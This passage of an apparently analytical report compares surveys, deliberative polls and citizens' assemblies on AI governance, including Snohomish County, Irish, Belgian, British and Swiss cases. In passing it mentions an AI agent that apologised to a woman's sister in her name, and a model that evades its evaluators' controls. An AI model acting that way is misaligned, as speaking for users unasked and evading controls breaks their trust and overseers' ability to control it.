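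### Group pressure

People in a group may also move closer together in their views because they don't want to stand out. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Liberal groups became more liberal, conservative groups became more conservative, and members of each group became more alike. The shifts also appeared in the answers people gave privately afterwards, so politeness in front of the others doesn't fully explain them.

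Fishkin replies that these groups lacked the features meant to prevent such shifts. A deliberative poll mixes people with different opinions, supplies arguments on both sides and doesn't ask the group for a verdict. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme. Fishkin was assessing his own method, but the number of groups makes this much better evidence about deliberative polls than an experiment on groups of like-minded people.

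AI could still be a harder case than most political subjects. Organisers can mix Democrats with Republicans, but it is less obvious whom to mix on AI. If people who are curious about AI are more likely to attend, most groups will have a majority of enthusiasts, and the sceptics may give way. Organisers could use the first survey to make sure each group includes several people who expect AI to do harm.

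Software that moderates the discussion removes the influence of a human moderator but may introduce its own. Over 90% of the American participants in the forum on AI glasses said the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions".

Even harmless influence within groups affects the statistics. Chang and colleagues used *t*-tests, which assume each person's answers are independent, but people who spend a weekend in the same group hear the same arguments. Suppose groups have ten members and belonging to the same group accounts for 5% of the variation in people's answers. This reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 393 American deliberators provide about as much information as 271 independent people. Some effects that were only just significant would no longer be significant.

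### People who did not take part

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that even in a perfect deliberative poll, participants stop resembling the public once they have deliberated, because they have heard arguments that everyone else has not. She objects that a government that adopts their conclusions asks other citizens to defer blindly to people they did not choose and whose reasons they may not share.

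Fishkin answers that the sample represented the public at the start, so the public would probably reach the same conclusions under the same conditions. He generally presents the results as advice to decision-makers and a contribution to public debate, not as binding decisions. But an average doesn't show what any one person who didn't attend would have concluded. After the forum on AI glasses, for example, 68% of American participants thought that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 18% were opposed.

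The objection is strongest when companies use the polls to speak for the public. Meta wrote that "the public" in five countries supported personalised AI, but it had consulted 887 participants. More accurately, most participants supported it under certain conditions after spending time considering the matter. The difference matters because opinion outside the forums can move the other way. In 2023, 49.8% of American participants thought before deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2025, 38.2% thought so before deliberating and only 47.2% afterwards.

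Lafont still thinks deliberative polls can help citizens challenge official policy or notice a problem that public debate has neglected. On that view, the reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages, because anyone can examine a reason and reject it. Researchers could show a new sample of people the main arguments from both sides of a forum and ask which ones they accept. If most of them rejected the arguments that had persuaded the participants, a company could hardly claim that the public would agree with its policy after some thought.

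## Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries on AI

The members of a citizens' assembly or jury draft recommendations, argue over the wording and vote, and the organisers hand the text to whoever has to make the decision. A deliberative poll, by contrast, ends with each participant filling in a questionnaire that somebody else wrote. Writing their own text lets assembly and jury members raise subjects that no pollster thought of, or attach conditions to their support. But a list of recommendations doesn't show how opinion is distributed, and members who need one another's votes may settle on wording that hides a disagreement.

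### How an assembly works

In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends deciding how their county government should use AI. Reporters had found that local officials in Washington were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The county council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly.

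The organisers posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group of 40 from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. They also delivered about 250 letters to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 for about 40 hours' work, and the organisers provided childcare. The lottery decided who got a letter and which volunteers got a place, but the volunteers were self-selected.

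New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents deliberating over the three weekends, but according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 people came on the first day and 29 voted at the end. The organisers had balanced the group of 40 by age, gender, race and geography, and losing more than a quarter of its members could easily have upset that balance.

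The members spent the first weekend learning from speakers, including law and computing academics, executives of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town. None of the speakers worked for the county. A councillor had suggested sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, so the members wrote rules for county employees without hearing from any of them.

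On the second weekend, facilitators asked the members to act out scenes, much as designers ask people to react to speculative objects. In one scene, a caller reports a heart attack to an AI phone system that doesn't seem to recognize how serious it is. The county has no such system; people answer its emergency calls, and an AI tool helps them decide what to ask. More than 95% of the members later voted that the county must immediately tell residents when they are dealing with an AI communication system, though they may well have wanted this before they saw the scene. A second scene, in which an AI operator took a call that no human was free to answer, would have tested how much the members' dislike of such systems depended on the system performing badly.

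The members then pinned proposals to the walls and commented on them with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. On the last day, they edited the wording on monitors at their tables and voted anonymously by phone. The running count appeared on a big screen, so late voters could see which side was winning. The organisers could have avoided influencing late voters by hiding the count until everyone had voted.

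### Thirty-five recommendations and a near miss

Of more than 50 proposals, 35 received the 80% of votes needed to pass. The members agreed unanimously on just one, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. They also voted that humans should always make the final decision, that residents should have legal recourse if the county leaks their data, and that a board of experts, residents and county staff should oversee the county's AI systems.

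The most revealing result may be the failure of a proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace an entire department or type of job. It received 79% of the vote and apparently fell one vote short, since 23 of 29 votes is 79.3% and 24 is 82.8%.

With so few voters, whether a proposal passes is partly luck. If 85% of the county's residents would support a proposal after the same three weekends, a random group of 29 would reject it about one time in four. If only 70% would support it, the group would pass it about one time in eleven. The final report also lists proposals that won between 50% and 80% as having "broad support", so readers can see the near misses. Readers can learn more from the vote on each proposal than from the list of 35.

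Members' freedom to set the agenda was also limited. One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators cut off discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to keep to the assembly's question and to what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix. A reader who looked only at the 35 recommendations might conclude that the members cared little about the environment. In Annenberg's surveys, data centres were the one subject on which opinion moved sharply during those months.

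The council had promised to receive the recommendations but had not promised to adopt them. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council formally thanked the assembly in July. Jared Mead, one of the councillors behind the assembly, expected to pass as many recommendations as possible but probably not all of them. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that Mead said he would be disappointed if the council filed them away.

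### Ireland and Belgium

In the two European cases, the members agreed on the principle that narrowly failed in Snohomish. IPPOSI, an organisation that brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, convened a jury of 24 people that considered AI in Irish healthcare from September to December 2024. According to the broadcaster RTÉ, any adult living in Ireland could apply, so the jurors came from a pool of volunteers. They began online, cross-examined expert witnesses and finished in person.

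The jury made 25 recommendations based on the belief that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports. It wanted a regulator that could license AI and punish breaches, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public. The jurors also endorsed the early use of low-risk tools that humans monitor, according to Health Manager, and told ministers in an open letter that AI was "a defining opportunity for Ireland". The health service's chief clinical information officer welcomed their emphasis on people, but he had sat on the panel overseeing the jury, so his response is weak evidence of what the government would do.

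Belgium held its panel while it chaired meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2024. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew 60 people by lot, as Agence Europe (2024) reports. The panel met over three weekends between February and April. Its members wrote a vision of which developments in AI are desirable and which are not, rather than a list of recommendations, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that facilitated the panel.

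*Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the first of the Belgian citizens' nine messages was that AI must assist humans and not replace them. Others dealt with deepfakes, economic power and the EU's position in the world. *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, shows that one was about the environment. The environment appeared in the main text of the Belgian report but in an appendix to the Snohomish one, probably because the Belgians were asked about AI's future in general and the Snohomish assembly was asked about county services.

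The Belgian members adopted their report "almost unanimously", according to IEU Monitoring (2024). It is easier to agree that AI should not replace people when nobody has to say who will pay to keep them employed. In Snohomish, Rhodes said the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while paying for an AI system that did their jobs. The Snohomish proposal named departments and types of job, and each member voted on it separately. The Irish and Belgian members may have agreed more than the Snohomish members did, or they may have disagreed just as much about a case their texts didn't mention.

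### Accuracy against explanations

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries held in early 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They chose 36 who roughly matched the population of England and had answered a survey question about automation much as the public had. The jurors heard from expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case involving the risk of reoffending.

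For each use, the jurors could choose among three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than any expert and explained nothing. The organisers set these levels to make the choice clear, not to match the performance of real systems. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

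| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain this pattern. In the stroke case, they said accuracy would save lives and doctors don't usually explain how they reach a diagnosis anyway. In recruitment, they doubted there was one best person for a job, so accuracy mattered less, and they thought feedback would help rejected applicants improve. In the criminal justice case, they thought an explanation could help an offender change and let people challenge a decision based on biased data. The few who chose system B for stroke or kidney patients thought an explanation might help them, for example to avoid a second stroke.

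Most jurors therefore seem to have valued explanations because people could use them. A regulator who read only the votes might write one rule for hospitals and another for everyone else. Reading the reasons might lead the regulator to ask instead whether the person affected could learn from the decision or contest it, and some hospital decisions would meet that test. One group compared a patient matched with a kidney to a lottery winner, who only needs to know that they have won. A patient the system had passed over would have more use for an explanation.

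The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the difference between the cases. A patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical systems, so the jurors heard about the benefits of accuracy from people close to those who would gain from it. Recruiters and criminal justice experts spoke about the other two systems, but no rejected applicant or defendant did. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in witnesses makes the cases harder to compare.

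The researchers ran the same procedure with two juries, so they could compare the results, which most assemblies cannot do. The juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. If all 36 jurors had voted independently, a difference at least this large would have arisen by chance about one time in 50. The chance of seeing one in at least one of the four uses would have been somewhat higher. Discussion may have moved the two groups toward different answers, so a single jury might have given a misleading result on recruitment.

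The votes also cannot show whether five days of evidence changed anyone's mind, because all the published votes were taken after the discussion. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Later, 31 chose the unexplained system for strokes. These answers are compatible, because the first question was about removing humans and the second was about explanations.

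Other evidence supports the finding that people put accuracy first when they have to choose. In the survey experiment *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants set a slider between accuracy and explainability for several uses of AI. By contrast, Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred AI that explains itself, but nobody had told them it might be less accurate.

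The trade-off between accuracy and explainability doesn't always exist, since a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. The three systems are also dated. Today's chatbots readily explain their answers, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer, and none of the three systems covered that possibility.

### From a recommendation to a value

People can want a human to be present and responsible without needing to know how an AI system reached its result. Over 85% of the British jurors chose a medical system that explains nothing, but the jurors also thought it part of a doctor's job to tell patients about a kidney decision and answer their questions. Their views need not conflict with those of the Irish jurors, who wanted AI in medicine always to work alongside humans. Pollsters and regulators often use the phrase "human oversight", which doesn't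 distinguish between having a responsible human present and knowing how the system reached its result.

A recommendation can also serve several values. In Snohomish, the rule that the county must identify AI systems looks like a demand for honesty, but the reason Rhodes gave was that nobody wants to explain a problem at length only to learn that they have been talking to AI. If most members agreed with her, a notice at the start of the call would satisfy the rule but not give them the person they wanted to talk to. Similarly, an agent that labelled its messages as AI-written would not have deceived the woman's sister, but it would still have apologised in the woman's name.

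The members in Snohomish drafted a list of shared values as well as recommendations. Organisers could make such a list more useful by asking each member to note privately, beside each vote, which value decided it. The British researchers similarly let jurors give up to three reasons. If 28 people voted for disclosure, 15 of them because they valued honesty and 13 because they didn't want their time wasted, the county would know that they agreed on the rule but not on its purpose. This difference would matter if somebody proposed a cheaper way to achieve one of the two aims.

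It is harder to tell whether the assembly changed what its members valued. Hillary Moralez, who called herself a Luddite, said she had arrived "hoping I could basically just stop everything". By the end she considered this "completely not an option" and saw a use for AI in translation. Others may have persuaded her. But the assembly's question was how the county should use AI, and the county already used it, so she may only have learned that her preferred answer was unavailable. An Australian jury on AI in healthcare considered a question that left more room for rejecting AI. According to *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, its 30 members discussed under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

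### Assemblies on frontier AI

All these groups considered how institutions should use AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced models. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

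Landemore and Tang start their argument from game theory. AI companies race one another, and so do the United States and China, and the race between the countries gives American companies their best excuse for not slowing down. Landemore and Tang think the situation is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one of them leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. All of them would prefer the stag, and a hunter chases the hare only after losing trust in the others.

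For example, suppose two companies each get 4 if both slow down, 3 from racing whatever the other does, and 0 from slowing down alone. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above 75%. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would get more than 4 from racing while its rival slowed down, so racing would be the better choice however much it trusted its rival.

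In a stag hunt, the players need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang say assurance takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But when a company engages the evaluators and they judge its models by its own thresholds, a rival has little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang argue that an independent assembly could be more credible.

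The argument holds only if governments value a safe shared pace more than a lead over their rivals. A government that prefers the lead is not in a stag hunt, and an assembly could not reassure it into slowing down. Members of the public also can't verify what happens inside a data centre, so they too would depend on evaluators. They could, however, judge how much risk is worth how much benefit. The surveys described earlier don't settle this, since large majorities think AI is moving too fast but few people want to halt it.

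The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, calls on international bodies to build both community assemblies and global deliberation into their work on AI. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. Many local assemblies could show which concerns recur in different places, but only if the organisers asked comparable questions.

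### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that ordinary people can make good decisions about a technical subject after a few days of lectures. Mead replied that the Snohomish members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. That is a fair comparison for county policy, because the councillors would otherwise decide. The members needed more help with the argument over a 15% or 5% error limit, because a sensible limit depends on what the system does and how often people make the same mistake. They later voted for audits whose frequency depends on each system's risk, which avoids applying one number to every system.

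Experts disagree about how likely frontier AI is to cause a disaster, and a lay assembly can't settle that. It could instead write conditional recommendations, for example that companies must stop training a model if evaluators find that it evades their controls. Members would then decide what risk is acceptable and leave specialists to judge whether a model exceeds it.

Whoever chooses the expert witnesses has a lot of influence, as the British juries show. Those juries had better safeguards than most. Three people with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias, the organisers published the materials, and the researchers who analysed the discussions had not designed them. Even so, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that helped to fund the juries, acknowledged that stressing the systems' accuracy without their limitations may have made jurors too trusting.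 Both juries heard the same witnesses, so their similar votes don't rule this out. Organisers who can afford two juries could give each one different witnesses and see which conclusions both reach.

Youngblood makes a related mistake when she takes the overlap between different groups' proposals in Snohomish as a sign that the ideas will have broad appeal, even though the groups had worked from the same information. The available accounts of the assembly also come mostly from people involved in it. KNKX and Cascade PBS covered the assembly after their own reporting had prompted it, and Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with a company whose chief executive had addressed the members.

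Assemblies are expensive for the number of people they consult. Payments to the British jurors alone, including expenses, came to £18,900, and the Snohomish assembly needed eight facilitators and had the support of five foundations. A poll of a thousand people is a better way to measure what percentage of the public gives each answer to a fixed question. An assembly is easier to justify when a government needs a workable rule and doesn't yet know what objections it will have to meet.

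Money spent on an assembly is wasted if nobody acts on the result. Belgium's panel first met two months after EU negotiators agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The panel's organisers acknowledged a gap between citizens' concerns and the Act, according to Press Club Brussels Europe's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*. In a speech published by Kurzy.cz, an EU representative praised the Act and told panel members "I take note" of their wish to contribute.

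The British juries had more effect. According to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, jurors and policymakers met again in May 2019 to discuss the findings. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, used the findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions. The strongest message of their interim report, according to WiredGov's *ICO launch explainable AI interim report*, was that context is key. The jurors' votes had shown the same thing. The regulator had consulted the jurors before writing its guidance and had the power to act on what they said.

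A global assembly on the pace of AI would find it hard to meet those conditions. Landemore and Tang want it to be independent of companies and governments so that all sides can trust it, but then no company or government would have to follow its advice. The Citizens' Track would give assemblies an official audience at the United Nations, but the governments taking part are also the ones racing to develop AI. An assembly could have both independence and influence if companies and governments committed publicly, before the members meet, to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any they reject.

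## Studies that put the same question through more than one method

When a survey and an assembly reach different conclusions, the organisers have usually consulted different people, often in different countries and about different things. A few projects avoid some of these problems by using more than one method on the same subject. The one that comes closest to a fair comparison was in French-speaking Switzerland, where the organisers recruited a citizens' assembly from people who had answered their survey.

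### A Swiss survey and the assembly drawn from it

EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva in 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people filled in a short online questionnaire. Of these, 177 offered to spend four days in the assembly. The organisers picked 40 of them by weighted lottery, aiming to match the population on age, sex, education and political position.

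Survey respondents worried most about malicious uses of AI such as hacking, with 81% very or extremely concerned. Deepfakes and disinformation came next at 77%, then loss of privacy (65%), AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable (63%), job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%).

Another question asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The full results show each priority's share of all answers, which is lower than the share of respondents who chose it. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* gives the top three as shares of respondents. Together, the two sets of figures imply that people gave about 1.87 answers each, so the other three priorities can also be converted to shares of respondents.

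| Priority for Swiss AI policy | Share of answers | Share of respondents | Place in the assembly's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | 68% | Part of one main issue |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | 41% | Part of two main issues |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | 40% | Preamble only, as limits on AI's decisions |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% | about 17% | A main issue |
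| Economic considerations | 6.2% | about 12% | No main issue |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | about 10% | Part of one main issue |

The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. Its members heard from experts and politicians, sorted their concerns into eight groups, and narrowed these to five main issues: the role of the state, access to AI and healthy use of it, work, telling human creations from AI-generated ones, and responsible practices. They wrote proposals on each issue, including a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

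In the preamble, the members stress human ties, ask that everyone remain free not to use AI, and call for limits on its power to decide for people. They sum up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master".

### Work, human ties and the freedom to refuse

The difference in task is enough to explain why work seems to have risen from a minor priority in the survey to a main issue in the assembly. Four days of discussion need not have made anyone care more about workers. Survey respondents could choose only two priorities, so many who were very worried about job losses must have chosen something else. Work still came fourth of six, which would also have put it on a list of five. Assembly members didn't have to prefer it to much else, because they merged some of their eight groups and dropped only one as a separate issue.

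The survey gave people no way to raise some of the assembly's other concerns. None of the published questions mentioned human relationships, dependence on AI or the freedom to refuse it. The woman whose agent apologised to her sister could have told the Swiss researchers that she feared hackers and deepfakes, but not that some messages should come from a person.

The assembly's members found AI useful and still wanted to be free not to use it. If other people feel the same way, their wide use of AI doesn't contradict their worry about it, though the EPFL AI Center calls the combination a paradox. In the survey, 87% had used at least one AI tool. To learn how many of the 734 agree with the assembly's members, the organisers could add "protecting human contact" to the list of six priorities and see how many choose it.

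Selection may also have contributed, since people who volunteer to spend two weekends talking to strangers may value human company more than people who don't. The volunteers were more likely than respondents overall to have a degree (49.2% against 44.0%) and less likely to place themselves on the right (6.8% against 11.2%). The lottery slightly reduced the political difference and overcorrected the educational one, as only 37.5% of the members had a degree. It could not correct for sociability because nobody had measured it.

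Few of the members were unemployed and most of their households had enough money, so immediate self-interest is unlikely to explain their concern for workers. Every member had answered the survey, so the organisers could check whether the members already cared more about the subject than other respondents did. If the members were typical, about seven of the 40 would have chosen workers as a priority, though by chance the number could have been anywhere from three to twelve. The main report from the EPFL AI Center gives the members' ages, education and politics but not their answers to the survey's questions about AI.

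The assembly itself may have strengthened the members' feelings about human ties. According to the preamble, they deliberated "as humans about AI", without using AI. They also spent four days talking in a group they rated highly for respect, which may have made them appreciate human company more than answering a questionnaire at home would have.

The preamble is also weaker evidence of what the members agreed on than the rest of their text. It summarises remarks they made at the end, whereas they formally approved the wording of the issues, objectives and proposals. Human ties appear in both the preamble and the proposals, one of which asks for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre to strengthen social contact. The freedom not to use AI and the limits on its decisions appear only in the preamble.

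### What the discussion may have changed

Discussion probably had more effect on the members' views on the government's role. In the survey, 31% said the Swiss government should be mainly responsible for governing AI, and 27% didn't know who should be. The members heard from two national politicians about governance and regulation, and later proposed a new federal office for AI. Many members may have had no opinion on who should govern AI until the assembly gave them a reason to form one.

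The members also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Marcel Salathé, the co-director of the EPFL AI Center, had introduced them to AI, including Swiss initiatives, and he spoke again the next day. The members may already have favoured the idea, since survey respondents trusted universities more than any other institution to develop AI responsibly. Even so, an organisation that could benefit from a proposal should not supply the main teacher. The members rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, which shows that they didn't feel pushed, but nobody had presented an argument against research funding, and they were unlikely to notice that it was missing.

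On the last day, 39 members completed another questionnaire. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. The EPFL AI Center covers this questionnaire fully in a separate report. In its main report, the Center doesn't say whether the questionnaire repeated the questions from the first survey, and the summary of the results there doesn't show whether the members became less afraid of hacking or more concerned about work.

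The 137 volunteers who did not attend would make a good control group, because they had also answered the first survey and offered to give up four days. They would need to answer the final questionnaire too, and it would have to repeat the original questions.

### A national survey and three communities

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of data and AI on society, designed a set of workshops to complement its national survey. For the survey, reported in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 3,513 UK residents from a probability panel answered questions in October and November 2024 about eight uses of AI, including facial recognition in policing, cancer diagnosis, decisions about welfare benefits, and driverless cars. In the workshops, described in O'Keeffe's *Making good* (2025), 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, in south London,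 discussed what "public good" meant to them and how AI might serve it.

Local people recruited the participants and helped design the sessions. They looked for residents who had experienced poverty or exclusion, or who belonged to a community that people in power don't listen to. About a quarter of the participants had a disability. The researchers used arts-based group events alongside interviews and observation. They did not try to make the group representative of the UK.

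People in both studies worried about fairness and wanted rules. In the survey, 54% feared that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The workshop participants wanted AI to benefit everyone and protect the most vulnerable, and wanted governance based on those values.

But the workshop participants also talked about social connection, the needs of future generations and how much say communities should have over the AI that enters their lives. They wanted AI used only where it was necessary and effective. None of these concerns is among the survey's main findings.

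The most likely reason is that the two studies started from different questions. The survey described a use of AI and asked about its benefits and risks. The workshops started with what makes a society good and then turned to AI, and the researchers deliberately made it easy for people to reject AI altogether. O'Keeffe argues that surveys that measure awareness or adoption of AI leave little room for what people want or need. Someone who thinks a hospital needs more nurses can say so in such a workshop, but a survey about robotic care assistants only lets her rate them.

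The participants and setting also differed. The workshops began a few weeks after riots in the summer of 2024, when immigration was a source of tension in Belfast and Southampton. People there may have stressed community because of the riots.

The survey measured differences between groups and changes over time, which the researchers could not have measured with 47 people. It found that 39% of the public were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The researchers had surveyed extra members of these groups to make this comparison. Concern about using AI to assess people for welfare benefits had risen from 44% to 59% in two years.

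The survey ended in November 2024, before the researchers and participants settled the workshops' main conclusions in March 2025, so it could not test them. In its next survey, the institute could ask whether AI should be used wherever it helps or only where it is necessary. It could also ask a random half of respondents to describe a good place to live before any questions about AI. If that half mentioned social connection more often than the other half when asked about AI, the starting point would explain at least part of the difference between the survey and workshop results.

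### A whole service and a single tool

Poll and deliberation results can also appear to conflict because the questions were about different things. *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, reports a poll of 2,050 UK adults in November 2025, in which 34% opposed using AI in social care and 29% supported it. But in deliberative research by Nesta, 83% of participants felt positive about social workers using a note-taking tool such as Magic Notes.

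Nesta suggests that learning about a particular tool gives people a more nuanced view. That may be true, but the poll asked about AI in social care in general, and respondents may have been thinking of robots washing their parents or software deciding who gets help. Taking notes is a much smaller job, and the social worker still makes the decisions. In the same poll, the most common worry about introducing AI was that relying on it would weaken human judgement and skill. Someone with that worry could oppose AI in social care and approve of the note-taking tool without contradicting themselves.

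Nesta could find out how much of the gap comes from the question by adding one line about note-taking to its next poll. If about 80% of respondents approved without any discussion, the deliberation would have added little to the level of support, though it could still have shown what people wanted in return. Nesta also held 18 sessions with 144 people on another tool, which analyses responses to public consultations, and collected their recommendations for its development as well as their views of its risks and benefits.

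### An AI that rations electricity

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that combined surveys, deliberation and speculative fiction. The jurors considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households get electricity, and how much, during shortages. About 100 people responded to online and street advertising, and the organisers selected 20 of them by a lottery designed to reflect the city's population. Only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

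The system existed only as an idea, so nobody could answer the jurors' repeated questions about what data it would use and how it would make decisions. To give them something more concrete, the researchers asked them in the third session to write a story of up to 15 lines about a future in which the system was in use. The story could be utopian or dystopian, and it had to say when and where it took place, who was there and what happened. The researchers then illustrated the stories using DALL-E, an AI image generator.

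Pop Stefanija and Heyman believe the stories and pictures helped bring out the jurors' values and form their opinions about what the system must never do. They may be right, but they don't compare the values the jurors mentioned before and after writing, or trace any of the jury's conclusions to a story. The researchers surveyed the jurors before and after the jury, but the article gives no figures from those surveys. If each juror had listed the system's three worst possible effects before writing and again afterwards, readers could see whether the stories had raised anything new.

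Another exercise offers better evidence of what fiction can add. The jurors had to decide which of two fictional types of household should have priority during a shortage, knowing little about either. They appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity, and found the choice difficult. The researchers concluded from the discussion that some moral dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

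That doubt does not appear in the jury's final list of seven principles. The principles require the system, for example, to meet everyone's primary needs, favour the disadvantaged and take users' objections into account. They all describe how the system should behave, and none requires it to leave some decisions to people. Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge that the list resembles the abstract principles experts usually write, which the jury was meant to improve on.

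The organisers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. The research project was about AI, so the organisers wanted to know how to design the system, not whether to build it. The story exercise reinforced this restriction because every story, even a dystopia, had to take place in a world where the system was already in use. Jurors therefore could not write about the city rejecting the system and insulating its houses instead.

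In a questionnaire after a session, one juror objected that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The organisers had designed the deliberation to exclude that question, but the juror could still raise it in the questionnaire. O'Keeffe's criticism of surveys therefore applies to some deliberations too. Whether people can reject a technology depends less on the method than on whether the organisers let them.

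### The missing comparison of all three methods

None of these studies gave comparable groups from one population a survey, a deliberation and a speculative object about advanced AI. The Brussels jurors went through all three methods, but each could affect their responses to the next, and only nine people finished. The BBC caravan and the Ipsos workshops differed in both participants and subject.

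The Swiss organisers could have made the comparison with the 177 volunteers they already had, all of whom had answered the first survey. After choosing 40 for the assembly, they could have randomly divided the other 137 into two groups, posted a speculative object to one group and sent the other nothing. Everyone would then have answered the same closed and open questions at the end of November.

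Groups of 40 and about 68 are too small to measure modest changes of opinion, because the comparison between them could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. But they are large enough to show which subjects come up. If 10% of the volunteers cared about some value, a random group of 40 would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one of them, though that person would still have to mention it.

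The table compares the studies that used more than one method, including the caravan and the GM Nation? debate on genetically modified crops.

| Study | Methods | Found by both | Found by one | Likeliest reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss project | Survey of 734; assembly of 40 | Privacy, protection from misuse, concern for workers | Assembly: human ties, freedom not to use AI | The survey had no questions on these; the assembly may have strengthened them |
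| Ada Lovelace Institute | Survey of 3,513; workshops with 47 | Fairness, protection by law | Workshops: social connection, future generations, community control | Different starting questions and different participants |
| Nesta | Poll of 2,050; deliberative research | Not comparable | No value clearly found by only one | The poll asked about a whole service, the deliberation about one tool |
| Brussels jury | Surveys, stories and deliberation with the same jurors | Not separately reported | Questionnaire: whether AI is needed at all | The organisers discouraged this question in the discussions |
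| BBC caravan and Ipsos | Exhibit with 50 interviews; workshops with 150 people | Transparency, human oversight, human connection | None clearly; caravan visitors described lost connection more concretely | The caravan showed one specific television |
| GM Nation? | Open meetings and forms; closed groups | Worry about GM crops | Open meetings: firm hostility from the start | Different participants, chosen in different ways |
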